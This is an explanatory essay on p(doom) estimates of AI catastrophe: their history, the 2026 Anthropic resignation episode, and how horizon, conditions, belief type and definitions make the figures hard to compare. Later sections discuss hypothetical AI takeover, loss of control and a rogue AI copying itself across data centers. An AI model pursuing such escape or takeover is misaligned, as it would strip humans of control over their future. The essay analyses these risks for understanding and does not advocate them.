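# P(doom) as a survey instrument: how informal estimates of AI catastrophe are collected, coded and compared

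## What p(doom) is and how it became a public statistic

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe. People state it as a percentage, as in "my p(doom) is 10%". Most speakers mean an existential catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, but many never define the term. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, written for the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) explained that some people mean the death of everyone, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

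Hundreds of p(doom) figures now exist. Most are informal estimates that people gave in a post, podcast, interview or talk, often in passing. Others come from fixed-wording surveys, in which researchers ask every respondent the same written question. Journalists and campaigners quote both kinds side by side.

### A degree of belief

The probability in p(doom) is subjective. It expresses how strongly one person believes something will happen, rather than how often it has happened before. Suppose two football teams have never met, and a viewer thinks the weaker one has a 20% chance of winning tonight. The viewer should then consider it fair to risk $4 to gain $1 by betting that the weaker team won't win, because they expect to gain $1 four times in five and lose $4 one time in five, which cancels out. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer from the AISafety.info team, uses a similar sports bet to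 show that a p(doom) of 20% does not require a historical record or a formal model.

Many familiar probabilities are based on counts of past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of many similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction has no such class because it has never happened. The class could be widened to include the extinctions of other species, but it is hard to say how relevant those are to AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* names three ways a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic (induction from past cases, deduction, and subjective estimation) and rejects induction for human extinction because the reference class is missing.

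A subjective probability can still be trustworthy if the person giving it has made many others. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record at predicting world events, who puts the chance of a ceasefire at 17%. The figure is useful because the forecaster has given the same probability for hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of them happened. Nobody has such a record for predicting the end of humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist who puts the risk at 10–20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reported.

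The main reason to state p(doom) as a number is that words are less precise. When Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her p(doom), she said she was an optimist. The interviewer asked whether that meant 0%. "No, no, more like 15%," she said. Another self-described optimist may mean less than 1%, and without the numbers nobody would notice that the two disagree.

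### What a survey question has to do

A survey instrument consists of the wording of the questions, the accompanying definitions, the answer options, and the order in which respondents see them. It should be reliable, so that a person whose belief has not changed gives the same answer again, and valid, so that the answer reflects what the researchers want to measure.

A survey question can be reliable without being valid. Asked "How much do you drink in a week?", one respondent might count only alcohol and say four glasses, while another counts every drink, including water, and says fifty. Both would give the same answers a month later. But the question is not a valid measure of alcohol use, because the respondents are counting different things, and averaging their answers to 27 glasses does not fix that.

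The question "What's your p(doom)?" has trouble on both counts. *What is "p(doom)"?* acknowledges that people's figures can shift with whatever they happen to be thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new. Such shifts make the measure less reliable, but outsiders will struggle to tell them from honest changes of mind. Someone who says 10% in spring and 20% in autumn may have learned a good deal over the summer. To separate the two, a researcher would have to ask the same person twice within a few days, which a podcast host has no reason to do.

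The validity problem looks worse, because two people with the same beliefs about the future can report different figures if one counts a dystopia that people survive and the other counts only extinction. A reader who sees 30% next to 5% will assume the two people disagree about AI, when they may only be using different definitions of "doom".

### From a forum comment to the newspapers

The programmer Tim Tyler, who doubted high estimates of doom, was presumably the first person to use the term p(doom). He used it on May 25, 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better and a center of the self-described rationalist community. Tyler wondered why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated" and suspected attention-seeking, writing that "Doom sells." His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our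 Final Century*. Tyler was referring to the end of the world in general, not to AI in particular.

Rationalists and AI researchers took up the shorthand and narrowed it to AI. It became more widely known in 2023. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 that March, and in May Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger. The same month, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The statement gave no probabilities, but people in the field were already offering their own. In a July essay for The Conversation, *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2023) described months of "P(doom)" predictions from executives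 and safety researchers.

By early 2024, people at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area were starting conversations by asking "What's your p(doom)?" Later that year, the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records, though most of the public had still never come across the term.

### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Huamani, 2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two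 months before his equity would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss the post as marketing for his old employer.

Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. His line about the end of the decade gave a date but no probability.

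The probability came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic. According to the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he replied 83 minutes after that line was posted. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

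Stanciuc calls Hubinger's estimate "unprompted", so there is no survey question to consult, and only the post can show what the 10% covers. Hubinger also used a different period from Coxon's. Coxon's ran to the end of the decade, which was a little over three years away (or a little over four, if decades start in years ending in 1), while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. He endorsed Coxon's claim and gave it a later deadline in the same post, and probably few readers noticed the change.

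Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways, but that he did not know what probability to give literal extinction.

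CBS News (2026) put Hubinger's figure, a "more than 10% chance", in a headline. On September 9, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, and Coxon appeared on CNN that evening. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic among millions of people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. Coxon's post had over 110 million views on September 9, according to Axios, and over 150 million on September 10, according to Forlini (2026). Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views by September 10.

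Earlier warnings had spread far less widely. Lichtenberg reported on September 10 that Jan Leike's May 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post about leaving Anthropic reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing, because the public was already angry with the industry and ready to listen. By September 2026, large majorities of Americans opposed having a data center built near them. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Hubinger's reply may also have contributed, since it gave reporters a percentage from a senior serving employee, and Axios wrote that it made the warning "vastly more explosive".

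Lichtenberg also refers to the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief comes to seem more plausible simply because people encounter it repeatedly. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view counts are not evidence about whether 10% is too high or too low.

Within about a week, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, attacked the number as unscientific. In October, the economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

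### Different questions in one column

To show that Hubinger was not an outlier, Axios listed his figure alongside those of Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The four figures appear below with the outcome and period that the article gave for each.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | the next decade |
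| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | none |
| Elon Musk | as high as 20% | "the risk" | none |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |

Read down the second column and Amodei looks the gloomiest of the four. The other columns take that conclusion away. Extinction within ten years is one way for extinction to happen at some point, and extinction at some point is one way for things to go really badly. For any one person with consistent beliefs, then:

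P(extinction within ten years) ≤ P(extinction ever) ≤ P(things go really badly)

One person could therefore give Hubinger's, Hinton's and Amodei's answers without contradiction, so the differences between the figures may not reflect any disagreement. Matching figures can be equally misleading, because a 10% chance within a decade is a far more alarming forecast than a 10% chance over several centuries.

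Readers compare them anyway. Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, a blog post of September 12, describes how Hubinger's estimate led him to an online list of p(doom) figures. The list gave 10–25% for Amodei, which Ronacher took as the "apparent probability of something bad happening". He had started with the probability of everyone dying, and he could not have told from the percentages alone that the outcome had changed.

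*Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the questions the term can refer to. Two of them are whether AI will kill us within 5 to 10 years and whether it will do so within 80 to 200. Others are conditional, such as whether we would die shortly afterwards if someone built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can), or if someone built superintelligence. King estimates that there are about ten more. A person could sensibly give a very different answer to each.

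*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart on a Simon Fraser University website, plots the estimates on one scale from 0% to 100%, but includes a warning that their conditions, periods and definitions of "doom" vary. The campaign group PauseAI goes further and ranks estimates from named individuals and surveys alongside the risk of Russian roulette and the yearly risk of a shark attack.

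P(doom) is difficult to use as a public statistic because people give their numbers in answer to different questions, many of them unstated, and others then put the answers in one column and compare them. A sound comparison of two entries requires working out which question each speaker was answering, often from few clues.

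## What an estimate leaves unsaid: period, assumptions and kind of belief

A complete p(doom) estimate has six parts: the outcome that counts as doom, the role AI must play in causing it, the period the estimate covers (its horizon), whatever it assumes will happen first (its condition), the kind of belief it expresses, and the date of the estimate. The kind of belief matters because people sometimes report the probability they reached by their own reasoning and sometimes adjust it for what others think. Hubinger's post is more complete than most informal estimates, but it specifies only three of the six parts.

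| Part | Hubinger's "over 10%" |
|---|---|
| Outcome | all humans die |
| Causal role of AI | AI kills them; unclear whether people killing with AI's help would count |
| Horizon | the next decade, so until September 2036 |
| Condition | none stated |
| Kind of belief | "I personally think", which suggests his own reasoning but doesn't rule out an adjustment |
| Date | September 8, 2026 |

The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed decades ago that expert predictions were often too vague to check. As Harford describes it, he responded by insisting on an objective definition and a deadline. For p(doom), the definition specifies the outcome and the deadline specifies the period. Even if two people agree on whether they mean extinction, takeover or disempowerment, differences in period, assumptions and kind of belief can change their figures by a factor of five or more.

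### How much AI has to do with it

Suppose a nuclear war kills almost everyone in 2040. A rogue AI might have caused it directly by taking control of the missiles and launching them. Generals might have launched them after an AI early-warning system reported an attack that wasn't happening. Or two governments might have gone to war because one feared the superintelligence the other was about to build. Most people would probably call the rogue launch an AI catastrophe. The war between governments is harder to classify, because no AI system did anything.

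PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* gives "AI causing a nuclear war" as an example of doom, a phrase that could cover one of these wars or all of them. In October 2026, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a p(doom) of 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom. He included "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a "causal role", which would seem to cover all three wars.

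Counting only wars that would not have happened without AI would exclude a war in which the generals just used a chatbot to draft memos. But by 2040 this test might include nearly every war, because AI may be so deeply involved in trade, politics and the military that no war would have started in quite the same way without it.

It can also be unclear whether an estimate includes misuse. Scribner describes two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts, in which humans either weaponize powerful AI or lose control of it. A terrorist designing a virus with an AI system's help is an example of the first, so someone who thinks of p(doom) as the chance of a robot rebellion will leave it out of their estimate.

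A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* uses toy numbers to show how much an estimate depends on which disasters are attributed to AI. The commenter imagined a 5% chance that AI directly causes an avoidable doom and a 50% chance that humans cause one with or without AI, with AI almost certain to accelerate both problems and solutions. Someone who counts only what AI does directly would give a p(doom) of 5%, while someone who counts every disaster that AI speeds up might say 50% or more.

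King notes that many people use p(doom) for dangers that don't involve AI, such as nuclear war and climate change. Including other causes can raise the estimate. Harford's article describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI systems forecast disasters. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

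### The period

Within two weeks of Hubinger's post, at least two publications had shortened the period its estimate covered. Shendruk quoted "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later described a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gave the same date, presumably for the same estimate. Both may have confused Hubinger's decade with Coxon's, which ended with the 2020s.

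To see how much difference this makes, assume for the moment that the risk is the same every year. If the chance of doom within t years is p(t), the chance of getting through those years is 1 − p(t). Getting through a longer period of T years means doing that T/t times in a row, so the chances multiply. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of doom within T years:

p(T) = 1 − (1 − p(t))^(T/t)

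We can treat Hubinger's estimate of "more than" 10% in ten years as exactly 10%. When he posted, the end of 2030 was about 4.3 years away and 2100 was about 74 years away.

p(4.3) = 1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 4.4%

p(74) = 1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%

So someone who believes the risk is steady could truthfully say 4%, 10% or 54%, depending on the period. If risk is steady, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over the whole decade, so the headline more than doubled the forecast by changing only the date.

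Omitting the period can also reverse a ranking. Axios' list gave no period for Hinton's 10–20%, which looked at least as high as Hubinger's figure. But Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, report that Hinton's estimate covers the next three decades. If the risk is constant, that is about 3.5–7% per decade, lower than Hubinger's figure.

Some speakers have no end date in mind. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who gave 50% for "an undefined time period". It also quotes Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, whose interviewer set a deadline by asking for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100. She said about 20%, off the top of her head.

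Others count from a future event instead of from today. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. Paul Christiano, who later became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Shortening Christiano's figure to "20% within ten years" changes the forecast, because his ten years start only when such AI is built, which might not happen until 2040 or at all.

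People use events this way because they expect the risk to vary from year to year. Constant risk is a good assumption for asteroid strikes, which are about as likely next year as in 2090, but most people who give estimates for AI expect the danger to cluster around the arrival of superintelligence. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* quotes Hubinger as writing that "the risk from present models is low" and reports that he was worried about superintelligence. His 10% for the decade should therefore not be read as 1% for each year.

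Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who now works on aligning superintelligence at the research organization Resolution, thinks the danger might come all at once. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects a "phase shift" between human-level AI and superintelligence. Researchers can currently supervise models because the models are weaker than people in many ways, and they have no data from after the shift. Models that behave well before it might generalize badly after it. As a small example, he recalled a DeepMind model from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but would write racist poems once the team trained it to write poetry.

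If the danger clusters like this, the formula can fail in either direction. Suppose Ben and Clara both think superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrives, and that AI is harmless until then. Both also think there's a 50% chance that it arrives within ten years, so both put the risk for the decade at 10%. But Ben expects it very soon, unless some barrier holds it up for a long time. He gives a 45% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 and 60% by 2100. Clara thinks it needs years more research but will almost certainly come, so she gives 5% and 95% for the same dates.

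| | By the end of 2030 | Within ten years | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 4.4% | 10% | 54% |
| Ben | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Clara | 1% | 10% | 19% |

Neither of them could ever reach 54%, because both think that superintelligence would probably turn out fine and that humanity only has to survive its arrival once. The formula instead treats each decade as a new, independent chance of catastrophe.

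Real people resemble both Ben and Clara. Irving, like Ben, expects superintelligence soon. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a summary of the interview, gives his timeline as roughly two to three years. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* described people more like Clara, who doubt that today's language models will lead to artificial general intelligence but expect it to be hard to align when it comes. Such people could give a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

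AIRO's forecasts may have a similar shape. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. If the chance by 2030 were exactly 0.5% and the yearly risk stayed constant, the total would reach only about 2.8% by the end of 2050. But both figures are upper limits, so this is weak evidence that the forecasters expect the yearly risk to rise.

The conversion is still useful for showing that the choice of period matters, but we can't use it to infer what a speaker would have said about a different period unless the speaker thinks the risk is constant over time.

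### What the estimate assumes

Christiano's estimate takes for granted that someone builds powerful AI. Such an estimate is conditional, and turning it into an overall p(doom) requires two more numbers. If C is the condition, then:

P(doom) = P(doom | C) × P(C) + P(doom | not C) × P(not C)

The vertical bar means "if". The chance of doom is the chance if C happens, weighted by how likely C is, plus the chance if C doesn't happen, weighted by how likely that is.

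Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for *Time*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. Later in October, he specified on X that the 50% assumes superintelligence is created, though in the essay it reads like an overall forecast. A reader could agree with him and put the risk at 1% if nobody creates superintelligence. Their overall p(doom) would then depend on how likely they think its creation is, even if their view of its danger stayed the same. If they are 90% sure that somebody will create it, their p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 45%. If they expect governments to step in and think the chance is only 30%, it is about 16%.

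Irving also wrote that he wasn't claiming precision, and that the 50% reflects several unresolved fundamental debates. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He wants AI development to pause now, which would lower P(C), at least for a while, and give researchers time to lower P(doom | C).

In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio partly explained his 20% estimate. He said he had combined several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI, or humans using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. If the second figure assumes human-level AI, multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so another input must have lowered the total, perhaps the chance that such an attack would fail.

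The working also reveals a horizon that the bare 20% lacks. The first input covers only a decade, so the result seems to cover about a decade too. And it allows a fairer comparison with Irving. If Bengio saw little danger without human-level AI, then his chance of catastrophe given human-level AI was about 20% ÷ 50%, or 40%. On a list, Bengio's 20% looks far more relaxed than Irving's 50%, but most of the gap comes from Irving taking for granted something that Bengio thought had only an even chance of happening in time. (The match isn't exact, since human-level AI is weaker than superintelligence and a catastrophe need not kill everyone.)

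Conditions also help to locate disagreements. King points out that two people arguing about p(doom) may really disagree about whether language models can become generally intelligent, whether general intelligence would quickly lead to superintelligence, or whether superintelligence would be hard to align. Someone who is sure superintelligence is coming and thinks it has a 10% chance of killing us has the same p(doom) as someone who thinks it has a 10% chance of coming and would certainly kill us, though they disagree about both how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be.

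Choosing a good condition is hard. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, recommends separating the chance of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the all-things-considered chance. A commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, because the techniques will have changed by then. The conditional figure could therefore be much too high as a forecast, and people would still quote it as one.

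### Can't be prevented, or won't be

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they dislike p(doom) as a single, unconditional probability. In a footnote to the book's list of experts, they call such a figure "defeatist" and say they would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. Someone may give a high figure because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't.

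Imagine that Daniel and Ruth both think there's a 20% chance that governments will agree to halt the development of superintelligence. Daniel doubts that a halt would last long.

| | P(doom) if governments agree to a halt | P(doom) if they don't | Overall p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 70% | 75% | 74% |
| Ruth | 2% | 92% | 74% |

Ruth and Daniel both say 74%, but a treaty to halt AI development would be extremely valuable if Ruth is right and would hardly help if Daniel is. A minister who hears only the number can't tell whose view it reflects.

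Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what happens if most experts are like Ruth but everyone assumes they are like Daniel. The minister concludes that nothing would work and doesn't push for a treaty. Other governments see this and give up too. This makes the halt less likely and raises Ruth's p(doom) toward 92%, so the experts' forecasts could help cause a disaster that was preventable.

Low figures can mislead in the same way. An optimist may say 5% because they are confident that humanity will see the danger and slow down. Someone who hears only the 5% may decide that there is no need to slow down, even though the estimate assumes that humanity will.

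This objection is best treated as a reason to add the condition rather than withhold the number. A doctor can tell a heavy smoker that cigarettes will probably kill him, and few patients would hear that as advice to carry on. People can predict how others will behave and still try to change it. One forum user put the chance that any human is alive in a hundred years at 7%, but at 98% if all AI research somehow stopped, which shows that the user did not think the outcome was fixed. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued similarly that it would be "crazy" never to give a bottom-line estimate of the chance of AI takeover, but that the numbers most worth discussing in practice assume a particular strategy for reducing the risk.

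An alarming forecast can also turn out wrong because it prompts people to act. Gaydio reports that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's post in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI. One letter is weak evidence, but Jones evidently thought a treaty could still help despite the estimate of "more than 10%".

Most people's choices barely affect the odds of an AI catastrophe, so they can reasonably forecast it from the outside, as defenders of p(doom) sometimes point out. This argument is less convincing for the people whose figures are quoted most. Irving told 80,000 Hours that probably fewer than ten people in the world could slow AI down if they all agreed to, and he had the chief executives of AI companies in mind. Amodei runs one such company, so the 25% chance he gives of things going really badly depends partly on his own decisions.

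Yudkowsky suggests asking people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. That question would distinguish Ruth from Daniel. But commenters on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* asked whose policy it would be, and whether "prevent" meant leaving a 10% risk, a 1% risk or none. Yudkowsky would need to name a probability to answer them. The plain number may be good enough for a quick conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes using it to decide what to discuss with someone who works at an AI company: the basic arguments if they say less than 1%, and what they should be doing about the risk if they say 80%.

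### Whose opinion it is

Answering questions in June 2024 at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He said a figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be more like 10–20%.

Hinton's figure above 50% was his independent impression, meaning what he believed from his own reasoning. His 10–20% was an all-things-considered estimate, which also gave weight to other people's views. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only "more than 50 percent", and Axios gave only 10–20%. Both figures are his, but a reader who saw both might think he had changed his mind.

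Adjusting for other opinions is sensible if you want to be right. If four friends each total a restaurant bill at $80 and you get $100, you have reason to suspect your own arithmetic. So 10–20% is arguably the better answer for a reader who can get only one estimate, from Hinton. It is the worse answer for a list that already includes some of the people whose opinions he adjusted for.

Suppose five researchers separately estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Anna, who is famous, arrives at 5% and says so on television. The other four each arrive at 45%, hear Anna's figure, and move halfway towards it, to 25%. Their independent impressions average 37%, but their all-things-considered estimates average 21%. Anna's opinion has a fifth of the weight in the first average, as it should, but three fifths in the second, because it counts once in her own answer and again as half of everyone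 else's.

The adjusted answers are also closer together. The five experts started 40 points apart and learned nothing new except what Anna thinks, but a reader who sees one 5% and four 25%s might think they had independently reached similar conclusions.

This would do less harm if everyone moved by the same proportion toward the group's true average, because the average would stay the same and only the spread would shrink. But people can adjust only to the opinions they hear, and they hear far more from Hinton and Musk than from a researcher who has never given an interview.

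When someone's estimate changes because they are reporting a different kind of belief, a reader who sees only the figures may think the evidence has changed. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports that his estimate rose about fivefold in just over a year, from 3.38% to 17.42%. Robins attributes most of the rise to no longer discounting his own reasoning, and says that nothing he saw in that year substantially changed his estimate of whether researchers can align a superintelligence.

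### The date

Even with everything else held fixed, p(doom) figures can go out of date quickly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his was over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. In Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot*, an episode of the show *Doom Debates*, the economist Noah Smith says his has risen since his previous appearance a couple of months earlier, when he put the risk of total extinction at 0.1%. He now expects extremely powerful AI to be like a genie before it is like a god, and he thinks a genie is more dangerous.

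The date of an estimate also determines when a relative period ends. "The next decade" ends in 2033 for an estimate made in 2023, but in 2036 for one made in 2026. If a list omits the date, readers can't tell which years such an estimate covers.

Legg gave his estimate, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT. At least one online list dates it to May 2025, apparently because somebody looked up the page then.

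## Extinction, takeover, loss of control and disempowerment

People who state a p(doom) usually use "doom" to mean one of five outcomes: extinction, AI takeover, loss of control, disempowerment or existential catastrophe. They often use these terms interchangeably, but in April 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance of most people dying at 20%, of an AI takeover at 22%, and of humanity irreversibly messing up its future at 46%.

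### Extinction and takeover

Extinction is the death of every human being. A disaster that kills 99% of people doesn't count, because about 80 million would survive and might rebuild. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who suspected that most people see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills 99% than between that war and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second difference was much bigger, because only the death of everyone ends human history.

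In an AI takeover, AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes. People might survive a takeover if the AI systems let them live. Extinction can also happen without a takeover, for example if terrorists use an obedient AI system to design a virus that kills everyone.

Forecasters disagree about what counts as seizing power. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research gives a strict definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. AI systems that go badly against their developers' intentions must end up with effectively all power, and they must not have got it through deals with humans that they largely kept. Christiano's looser definition counts any world that AI systems govern if people failed to make those systems share human values or care a lot about helping. If AI systems bought up the world's companies, land and media over 50 years at fair prices, the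 result could be a takeover under Christiano's definition but not under Greenblatt's.

### Loss of control

Humans lose control when they can no longer direct or stop advanced AI systems. The loss may be temporary, as it would be if a rogue AI system copied itself to a thousand data centers and engineers needed three weeks to shut down every copy.

Official definitions differ on whether this would count. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The EU's code of practice for AI developers refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no minimum duration, so the three weeks would qualify. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by Bengio, also requires "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude this case because the engineers had a path, though a slow one.

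In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for an agreed definition of loss of control and found none. The broadest definition they quote comes from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which lists an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions as a loss-of-control scenario. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200, so the probability of loss of control would be 100%.

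Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees instead, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to contain. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Someone who gives a probability for loss of control without specifying the degree could mean anything from an everyday event to human extinction.

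On the day Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, Axios quoted him as expecting that "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence if we build it without more robust alignment. He added that most people "could die" if that happened. He therefore expected permanent loss of control under that condition, but called mass death only possible.

### Disempowerment

Disempowerment means humanity loses its influence over its own future. This can happen in a day through a takeover, or over decades without one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the slow version requires neither a plot by AI systems nor a sudden jump in their abilities.

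One argument that AI could disempower people starts from the fact that companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people leverage even where they can't vote. They could lose it even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. If AI systems come to do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge will lose out to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, but the companies that want to replace them will have more and more money to spend on lobbying.

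Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may get richer while their share of economic power shrinks toward zero. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate of an "additional 50% chance" that humanity gradually cedes control to artificial general intelligence in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, war or a mixture. Critch placed most of this probability between 2030 and 2040 and expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. A survey question about disempowerment by 2040 would therefore capture most of the risk he describes, but one about extinction by 2040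 would not.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while human influence declines. If failing institutions could no longer keep chip factories and power stations running, progress might stall and people might recover some of their influence. This possibility does not make forecasts of a slow decline less worrying in the short run, but it is a reason to doubt that the decline would be permanent.

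### Existential catastrophe

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) reconstructs Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe as either the premature end of intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic, permanent loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. The definition specifies a premature end because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable, so every species dies out at some point. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which Greaves considers essentially equivalent.

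Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilization) and unrecoverable dystopia (a civilization locked into a terrible form). Unlike these, lesser disasters allow recovery. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for disasters that affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery.

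Bostrom and Ord both use "humanity" broadly. Bostrom means any intelligent life that originates on Earth. Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to, in a passage quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis. Greaves concludes from this broad usage that an AI takeover that wipes out humans need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI systems go on to create huge numbers of beings with good lives. Most people who give a p(doom) would surely count the death of every human as doom, whatever came afterwards, but the philosophers' definition doesn't always count it as an existential catastrophe.

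The word "desirable" also makes the estimate depend on values. Two people who agree about everything that will happen can still disagree about the chance of an existential catastrophe, because one would be content with a future that the other finds worthless.

"Permanent" causes a different problem, since nobody alive at the time could be certain that a disaster was permanent. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of eventual overthrow and thinks it should still count, because nearly all of the future's expected value would be lost. "Permanent" therefore has to mean "very probably permanent" in practice.

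### Five futures

The table applies the definitions to five futures. The death of everyone counts as an existential catastrophe, as it would for most speakers, unless people freely chose successors who flourish.

| Future | Extinction | AI takeover | Loss of control | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to engineer a pandemic that kills everyone | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
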